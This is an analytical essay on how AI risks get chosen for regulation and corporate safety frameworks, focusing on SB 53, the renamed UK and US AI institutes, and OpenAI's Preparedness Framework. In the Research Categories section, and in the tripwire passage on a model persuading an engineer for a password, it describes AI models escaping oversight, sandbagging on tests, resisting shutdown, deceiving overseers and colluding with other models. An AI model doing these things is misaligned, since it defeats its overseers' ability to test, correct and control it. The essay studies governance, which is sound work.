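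SB 53 has also been defended as only a first step, meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma this is supposed to ease, which is that acting early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. But most of the evidence will concern risks that already fit SB 53's definition. For example, legislators who read the companies' reports in 2028 may learn a good deal about cyberattacks but nothing about slow changes in public opinion.

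Legislators can also learn from events that the law missed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed a narrow definition of the incidents to watch for, centred on models that get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that in November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

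Supporters of a narrow law can argue that other laws cover the remaining risks, and in California this is partly true. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, which requires companies to assess the risks that companion chatbots pose to children and prepare for conversations about suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Most of its provisions apply only to chatbots that children may use, so adults depend on other rules. Another new law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

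These laws also bear on the complaint that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and within a year passed several laws on children and work. Those later laws might have been stronger without SB 53, but the legislature clearly remained interested in AI after passing it.

### Two institutes with new names

The remits of the British and American AI institutes matter because they guide what the staff test, and governments often rely on the results.

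Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's founding paper listed four subjects for it to evaluate: capabilities that could help people carry out attacks, effects on society (including biased outputs), the security of the AI systems themselves, and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also got a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

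The US institute began at about the same time. The Commerce Department wanted it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers study both emerging risks and known impacts. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluations were now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This criterion favours risks that someone can already show, as does the Indian catalogue's objection to speculative scenarios.

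Lutnick also gave the center two new tasks: looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and opposing what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The second task doesn't address a risk from AI, but the center's staff have to spend time on it.

The British institute's published research changed less than its remit. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of models' safeguards, but not bias. Its joint tests with the Americans later that year had a similar emphasis, so the 2025 announcement mostly confirmed existing practice on bias. The institute also kept studying subjects that its new name doesn't suggest. In July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. That December, its *Frontier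 AI Trends Report* covered political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A security institute was therefore studying slow manipulation of opinion, which meets almost none of the criteria in the American state laws.

The change in the American center's work was easier to see. In the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center compared their performance and security with those of American models, and also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This tested only for a slant towards one foreign government, so an assistant that favoured its American owner's views would pass.

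Publications are an imperfect measure of either institute's work, because both also test models confidentially. Staff numbers and budgets for each subject would better show what renaming the institutes changed.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits changed their declared scope even more than the institutes did.

| Summit | Declared scope |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable "frontier" models, especially misuse and loss of control |
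| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "People, Planet and Progress", with seven themes that included skills, inclusion, science, access to AI resources, and safe and trusted AI |

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government publicly explained why it was leaving misinformation, bias and mass automation out of the programme. It recognised them as possible harms but said that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with them, although it could not oblige international bodies or other governments to act. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit was broader than the programme and mentioned fairness, bias and privacy before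 turning to frontier AI.

The emphasis at Paris was almost the reverse. The final statement dealt with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and barely covered catastrophic risks. About 60 countries signed it, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government complained that the statement didn't address the harder questions about national security, and gave a similar reason for renaming its own institute a few days later. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

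Loss of control remained part of international discussion, but it moved from the leaders' declaration to a scientific report. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the Paris summit by a panel of experts that governments had set up after Bletchley, covered it at length. The report treated the risk more carefully than the declaration had, but included no promise of action. At New Delhi, safety was one of seven themes. By then, someone worried about catastrophe could have made the opposite complaint to the one Marsh made about Bletchley.

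## How AI developers choose which risks to track

OpenAI had published two editions of its safety framework before California required large developers to publish one. The two editions list different risks, which OpenAI chose using different methods. In 2026, OpenAI wrote a third list for regulators, which restored a risk it had dropped a year earlier.

### Tripwires in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, including a model's ability to copy itself and do AI research. OpenAI chose them by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would have to go off before any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine.

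A capability that harms nobody by itself can still belong on a developer's list of tracked risks if it gives early warning of a more serious one. Suppose a model could escape from its developer only by persuading an engineer to give it a password. Testing the model's ability to persuade people would give the developer some warning. OpenAI accordingly put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) in the persuasion category.

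Each category had four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified.

### The five criteria

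In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the tripwires with criteria that each risk must meet on its own. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI tests for the capability before each release the framework covers. A model above the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one above the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

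A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify a specific causal pathway by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the pathway into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and tests what information an attacker could get from a model at each stage.

A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. This depends on the available tests as well as on the danger, so a risk could fail the criterion in 2025 and meet it in 2027 simply because someone invented a better test.

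OpenAI defines a *severe* harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would not count as severe, although its death toll would be six times California's threshold. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

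An outcome is *net new* if nobody could bring it about without frontier AI, using only the tools available in, for example, 2021. The criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because OpenAI applies it to an outcome at a particular scale, by a particular kind of attacker or for a particular cost. For example, chemical attacks by people with only basic training could be net new, even though chemical attacks in general are not.

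Finally, a harm is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people feel it at once, or if it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it. If a harm builds up slowly and people can correct it, a developer can reasonably wait to respond until it appears, as long as somebody is watching for it and has the power to reverse it. The criterion gives the wrong result for harms that people could reverse in theory but would not in practice.

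### The effect of requiring all five

A risk must meet all five criteria, so the test is stricter than any one of them. If a risk has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances are independent, it has about a 17% chance of meeting all five. To have an even chance of meeting all five, it would need about an 87% chance on each.

The chances are unlikely to be independent. To be plausible, a risk needs a causal pathway to severe harm, and to be severe, it needs a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm. A risk that meets one of these criteria will nearly always meet the other, so the five criteria behave more like four, and the overall chance rises to about 24%. Plausibility is also linked to measurability, because it is easier to design a test for a well-understood pathway. Meeting one criterion can also make another harder to meet. If a harm is net new, for example, there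 are no past cases against which to check a test. In principle, the overall chance could be anywhere from zero, if every risk fails at least one criterion, to 70%, if the same risks meet all five.

Mistakes also accumulate because a risk must meet all five criteria. If reviewers judge each criterion correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will wrongly exclude 41% of the risks that meet all five and wrongly admit about 7% of those that fail exactly one. A company might prefer to err toward exclusion because tracking is expensive, but that is an odd choice for risks that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns something significant, so it may later add a risk it wrongly excluded.

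Strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another. But OpenAI seems to have applied the test somewhat flexibly to AI self-improvement. It justified tracking self-improvement as a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", which names only three of the five criteria and qualifies "irremediable" with "potentially". It described the danger as an acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track, with consequences that would be hard to predict. OpenAI can measure how much a model helps its researchers, but it has no comparable way to measure how that help would lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI was probably right to track self-improvement anyway, but it did not apply the test as flexibly to persuasion.

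### Persuasion, tracked in 2023 and dropped in 2025

The 2023 edition defined persuasion risks as the risks of a model convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI worried that a model could produce it at almost no cost. A model at the medium level would be as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At the high level, it would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At the critical level, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

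The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would therefore stop assessing models for this risk before release, and would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. These measures can limit the damage from a persuasive model but would not prevent its release, which a high score could have done under the 2023 rules.

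OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide remedies, and mentioned its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing where content comes from. But the need for such remedies doesn't distinguish persuasion from the risks OpenAI still tracks. For biological weapons, its table of safeguards includes a commitment to contribute to pandemic preparedness and better public policy, and for cyberattacks it includes better policies on cyberdefence. Tracing the origin of content also does little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

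OpenAI's other reason was that persuasion did not meet the criteria. The company didn't go through them one by one, but the arguments would look something like this.

| Criterion | Why persuasion might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A model that could convince almost anyone could extract secrets or help someone control a government | The path from changed beliefs to thousands of deaths has many steps |
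| Measurable | Experimenters can compare people's beliefs before and after a conversation | A short experiment can't reproduce months of use |
| Severe | Control of a government could lead to war | A manipulated election kills nobody directly |
| Net new | Nobody could hold millions of persuasive conversations at almost no cost in 2021 | Propaganda and advertising already reached millions |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People may not want to undo a change in their own beliefs | People can change their minds again |

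OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm, but this can explain only part of the change. The 2023 edition already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to "many individuals", and OpenAI tracked persuasion under that definition. The 2025 edition changed "many" to "thousands". A larger change was that OpenAI stopped asking whether persuasion could be one step in a catastrophe and required it to qualify through harms of its own.

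In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the requirement's purpose, since there is less need to prepare for harms that people can deal with after they start. But he argued that persuasion can disable the people who would have to respond. Once a model has convinced them of something, they may see nothing to correct, and it might even convince them that it is not very persuasive. In his view, OpenAI had considered ordinary, reversible persuasion and assumed that the danger would stay that way.

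This is a good argument about the critical level, which is far beyond an ordinary influence campaign. It works less well for the persuasion OpenAI's investigators now deal with, such as fake accounts that push a political message, because people can expose and stop those. But the severity criterion requires only one plausible threat model within a capability area to be severe enough, so OpenAI could not exclude the whole area by showing that most persuasion is mundane.

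The best defence of the decision is that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, as a safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously. He also considered its effects more mixed than those of help with a weapon. As an example of a good effect, Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. But that research also suggests that persuasion can be measured to some extent. And mixed effects can't be decisive, because OpenAI describes all of its Tracked Categories as dual-use.

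OpenAI puts severe risks that it can't yet measure rigorously, such as autonomous replication, in its Research Categories. If measurement was the problem with persuasion, OpenAI could have put it there too. Its argument for keeping persuasion out of the Tracked Categories is therefore much stronger than its argument for removing it altogether.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote to Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, to people who understand little about AI, and to people in authoritarian states. Her point about children shows how much the severity criterion excludes, since a model could ruin children's lives one at a time without causing thousands of deaths. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, also wrote to them and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. He offered no evidence,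 and a company that only wanted revenue might have written an even shorter framework.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks a lower priority just as their systems got close to posing them. That timing is easier to check than a company's motive. Her suspicion would have some support if the last models that OpenAI scored for persuasion were approaching the high level. If they were far below it, OpenAI would have gained little by dropping the category.

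The policies that now cover persuasion can also change. One is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which prohibited political manipulation in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One of them, human agency, includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its current models do not fully reflect the new version. The Model Spec sets out what a model should do, so it can't replace a test of how persuasive the model would be if someone misused it.

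### Research Categories

Research Categories are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI puts a capability there either because nobody can yet measure it rigorously or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. The second reason partly keeps the tripwire idea. Deception, which was part of persuasion in 2023, is now part of "undermining safeguards", and social engineering is part of "long-range autonomy".

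| Research Category | What a model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use, for example by underperforming on purpose | Use testing methods that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
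| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with other models or sabotage safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat or develop a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

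None of these categories has a High or Critical threshold, so no test result in them can by itself block a release. Two of the responses apply only if the model has also crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category. For example, a model might learn to deceive its overseers while its skills in biology, hacking and AI research all remained below High. OpenAI could still decide to hold it back, but the framework would not require it to. A defender could reply that a deceptive model with no dangerous skills can't do severe harm. That is true only if the three Tracked Categories include every dangerous skill, which is the assumption that the 2023 edition warned against. (thezvi objected particularly to the demotion of autonomy.)

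OpenAI's planned response to autonomous replication is to move it from a Research Category to a tracked one, but OpenAI doesn't specify what finding would trigger this. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, receives periodic reviews of each Research Category and judges whether the evidence is strong enough to recommend a change. OpenAI has committed to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible, but it has set no deadline. Without a deadline or a stated condition for the move, OpenAI could defer tracking the risk indefinitely.

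OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how a severe risk can fail a developer's criteria for tracking on measurability alone. OpenAI points out that the necessary expertise is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, all of which make an attack less likely. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but this limits what OpenAI can measure and would do so even if the danger were high. Consulting the government is a reasonable solution because officials can see the classified information, though it leaves the public with no threshold to hold OpenAI to.

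### A list for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The new framework lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

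| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or grave injury to thousands | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked, with four levels | Dropped | Listed, with no tiers |
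| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked separately | Part of loss of control |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked, with chemical and biological | Research Category | Listed, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |

The law is the most likely reason OpenAI listed manipulation again. It appears on the list OpenAI wrote for regulators but not on the earlier one it wrote for itself. The EU code includes harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must assess, while a change in public opinion would not meet California's definition. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk takes its figures from California's but omits serious injuries, which California counts along with deaths.

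The law changed OpenAI's handling of manipulation much less. For the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Manipulation has no tiers, so it's unclear what finding would lead OpenAI to judge that risk unacceptable.

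OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before it. This is partly right for slow effects, such as those of the assistant that gradually shifts its users' opinions. But OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Investigators who look for campaigns will search for groups of suspicious accounts. If the assistant's slant were an accident of its training, there would be no campaign or suspicious accounts for them to find.

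The lower figures for deaths and damage may also matter less than they seem to. The second and third tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI devised those thresholds for harms that would kill thousands, and now uses them in a document about harms that could kill as few as 51 people. A model below those thresholds might be capable enough to cause the smaller harm. OpenAI could reply that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous at either scale, so the same threshold works for both. That argument is more convincing for pathogens, which spread, than for cyberattacks, because attacking one hospital takes less skill than attacking a national grid.

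OpenAI has tiers for loss of control, but it describes them as exploratory too, except those for self-improvement. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. The tiers at least give outsiders something to ask OpenAI about. The legal framework therefore gives some risks that were only Research Categories a more definite place in OpenAI's decisions. The Preparedness Framework is still broader in other respects, because it doesn't depend on a legal threshold for computing power.

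### Criteria that companies borrow from each other

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its criteria, and thezvi traces to Meta the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI also notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel an Anthropic policy.

Borrowing is often a good idea, since a company can learn from a rival's mistakes and outsiders can compare similar policies more easily. But it makes agreement between companies weaker evidence that they have chosen the right risks. If five developers independently left out persuasion, that would be some reason to think it unimportant, but if they had all copied the same criterion, their agreement would count for little more than one developer's judgment. The 2023 edition of OpenAI's framework included persuasion, which thezvi praised because he found it missing from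 similar frameworks at other labs. When OpenAI dropped it, the other companies lost a source of test results that could show them what they were missing.

Even so, companies with similar criteria can end up with different lists of risks, as when one developer left out AI research and development. Either that developer and OpenAI judged the facts differently, or one of them applied the criteria more loosely.

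OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". The conditions would slow such a race, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause affects only how well OpenAI protects against a risk it already tracks, so it could not bring back a risk that every company had dropped.

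### Who can add a risk

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on the Preparedness Framework as the company's "leadership". The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI specifies that leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse decisions, and one of its committees can review them.

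OpenAI's advisory group has no formal control over the agenda, but it can influence the list of tracked risks through its expertise and its choice of which findings to take seriously. Employees may report violations of the framework, and OpenAI takes advice from outside experts when it thinks this is appropriate, but neither the employees nor the experts have a formal right to nominate a risk and receive a reasoned answer.

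The procedure for the Frontier Governance Framework is more legalistic. OpenAI lists the people who may propose an update: the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chiefs of security and compliance, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary, which gives lawyers considerable control over the agenda. They will probably ask first what the law requires, so a risk that no law covers would need an executive to support it.

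OpenAI has also promised to present material changes to two boards or their committees and to publish its justification within 30 days. If it wanted to remove harmful manipulation again, it would have to explain why in a document that regulators read. The Preparedness Framework also has a change log, which recorded the removal of persuasion. But thezvi warned that the log was incomplete, and it omits the removal of the search for unknown unknowns. He considered this removal a serious loss. The 2023 edition required OpenAI to allow for dangers it couldn't yet name, but the company now revises the list after somebody has named them. An unknown risk can't meet the first of the five criteria, which requires a causal pathway to harm that someone can describe.

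The list may change again when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for a broader approach than the current edition takes.

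## Counts of which risks policy documents and research papers cover

OpenAI's change log shows that one company stopped tracking persuasion. To find out whether AI policy in general omits persuasion, researchers can compare many documents using a coverage map, a table that scores which documents address which risks in a common list. Counts of research papers can show which risks scientists study.

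### How to make a coverage map

To count which risks documents cover, researchers start with a list of risks, because documents use different words for the same harm. One law may refer to discrimination where another refers to fairness. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues note this lack of shared concepts in AI law in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. After listing the risks, researchers choose a set of documents, write a scoring rule, and have people or language models apply it. Finally, different raters score some of the same documents to check that the results don't depend on who did the rating.

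Scoring how well a document covers a risk is hard because raters can disagree about what counts as coverage. Suppose a document gets 0 for no coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for good coverage. California's SB 53 would clearly get 2 for cyberattacks and 0 for gradual manipulation of opinion. The EU AI Act's score for gradual manipulation is debatable, because the clearest support for covering it is in a recital. A rater who counts every mention would give the Act at least 1, while one who counts only duties that clearly apply might give it 0.

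If two raters agree, the scoring rule is probably clear, but it may still be a bad rule. For example, raters told to ignore a law's recitals will agree that the law does not cover a risk, even if the recitals repeatedly warn about it.

### A thousand policy documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have mapped the laws, standards and other documents in AGORA. A pilot covered more than 950 documents (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025), and an April 2026 update covered more than 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The table shows the risks at the top and bottom of the two rankings.

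| Edition | Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Governance failure; security vulnerabilities and attacks; lack of transparency | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Update, April 2026 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation; centralisation of power; environmental harm |

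Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact with each other, and AI welfare is about harm to the systems themselves. The two editions largely agree, but this is weak confirmation because most of the documents appear in both.

Governance failure, meaning that laws and institutions don't keep up with AI, probably doesn't belong among the most covered risks. A bill that tells an agency to manage risk contains plenty of language about governance without addressing that problem, but the language model that did the scoring often counted such language as coverage of governance failure. In an earlier version of the results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to conclude that governance failure was among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still lists it there, with a more general warning that the model overstates coverage in documents with governance-related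 language.

Before the pilot, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET. Six documents may be enough to reject a poor model, but they don't reliably test how well a model recognises rare risks. If 5% of documents address a risk, there is a 74% chance that none of the six does, in which case the comparison can't show whether the model would miss it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation study and uses spot-checks in the meantime to find misclassifications. For the update, the team replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions to reduce its overconfidence, according to Learn By Doing With Steven's summary of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

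When the model overstates coverage, its low scores, such as the one for AI welfare, are more credible than its high ones. But it seems to understate coverage when it classifies economic sectors. It relies heavily on explicit sector terms, so it could count a law that applies to every employer as not covering hotels because the law doesn't mention them. Hotels and restaurants are in fact among the least covered sectors, along with the arts and real estate.

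The counts depend as much on the choice of documents as on the scoring. Most of AGORA is English-language US government documents, mainly federal, and many are only proposals. Learn By Doing With Steven reports that 44% of the documents written as binding law are in force and 43% are defunct. A count of documents therefore gives a defunct bill the same weight as the EU AI Act. If twenty members of Congress introduce similar bills on one risk and all of them fail, that risk will look well covered. MIT's interactive charts let readers select only enacted documents, which removes this problem but not the bias toward American documents.

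MIT's researchers suggest that the well-covered risks may be ones that policymakers have discussed longer, that existing legal and technical tools can address, or that match established regulatory concepts. Privacy fits all three descriptions. Schiff suggested something similar about the American federal documents he studied, which were more specific about problems with a technical fix.

The map partly supports both complaints about what AI governance leaves out. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, societal risks and risks specific to frontier AI both tend to get little coverage, or coverage at only a few stages of a system's life. Documents mention risks most often when discussing the deployment and operation of AI and less often when discussing data collection, which suggests that policymakers mostly try to control harms late in a system's life. However, the model tends to apply the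 deployment and operation stages too broadly, which would exaggerate this pattern.

### Safety and ethics at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted research papers to test whether the field of AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. The study covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences specialise in machine learning or language processing, and three in AI ethics.

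A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as loss of control, misuse and catastrophe. Ethics meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The model was instructed to label doubtful papers as safety or ethics, and a second round removed those in which the concern was only a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

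| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics papers combined | 90% | 49% |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers, even though the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total number of papers roughly tripled. The fall in the last row comes entirely from the growth of safety papers. Counts alone can't show whether ethics would have grown even faster if fewer researchers had gone into safety.

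Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 6 of those mention it only as an attribute of a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities. By comparison, 442 ethics papers, or about one in ten, mention race.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Under the instructions, work on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Silva calls the finding that research on race belongs to ethics "partly true by construction" and therefore relies on three measures that are supposed to be independent of the classes: how often safety papers mention race, which words papers use for racial harm, and where papers on race appear.

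The count of 8 safety papers that mention race depends on which papers the instructions classed as safety. It would have been higher if they had put work on biased chatbots in that class. The evidence on vocabulary is better. Among 254 papers in which race is a substantial topic, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety. That count includes papers on safety measures that backfire, such as filters for toxic language that harm speakers of African American English. But the model that coded the vocabulary had access to each paper's class, safety or ethics, which may have influenced its coding.

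Where the papers appeared doesn't depend on how anyone defines safety. Of the 254 papers with race as a substantial topic, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Such papers make up about 8% of the work at those conferences, 0.6% at the language-processing conferences, and 0.06% at the machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears. The study looked for them only within the safety and ethics classes, so it probably missed some, but hardly enough to close the gap. Researchers who attend only machine-learning conferences will therefore seldom encounter work on racial harm. The counts don't show whether reviewers reject such work or researchers prefer to submit it elsewhere.

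In another comparison, about 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. But the coding rule did not count catastrophic risk as such a harm, so an abstract about preventing human extinction would count only if it also mentioned another harm. The figure therefore measures attention to social harms rather than concern for people in general.

Papers on catastrophic risks are also scarce. Silva assigned each safety paper one main topic, and only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist control, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nine times as many papers had race as a substantial topic, though this comparison is rough because race didn't have to be their main topic. Another 761 safety papers were about interpretability (working out how models reach their answers), many of which may have been written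 with catastrophes in mind. The study also excluded preprints, workshops and company reports, so it leaves out much of what AI developers publish about dangerous capabilities. Still, someone who judged the field by its main conferences could reasonably complain that it neglects catastrophic risks.

### Whether the raters agreed, and on what

To check the labels, Silva had a second language model classify samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper (as safety or ethics) or drop it, and on 85% of decisions about whether the concern was central enough.

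Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. For the decisions about centrality, kappa was only 0.46, although the models agreed 85% of the time. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because most papers passed. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract named Black communities, so the finding that safety papers don't name them doesn't depend much on which model read the abstracts.

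One of the study's researchers then reviewed all 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 96. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could not detect papers that both models misread in the same way. Both models also used the same definitions, so their agreement isn't evidence that the definitions were right.

How many papers count as safety research depends on how safety is defined. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller also sorted conference papers into safety and ethics, but their definition of safety was broader and included general work on reliability. Silva found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. Silva's model put 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics in the same class, but only 27% of the papers they called safety. It put most of the remaining safety papers in reliability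 or general machine learning.

Silva chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks require action under developers' safety frameworks. That is a good reason to use it, but anyone who cites the growth from 0.5% to 6.4% should say that it refers to research on highly capable systems. The figure excludes older and broader work on making AI reliable.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those with keywords from either field, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 45% used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. They linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

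In the study, 83% of the collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about 51% if co-authors had paired up at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with each other, and ethics researchers 68.2%.

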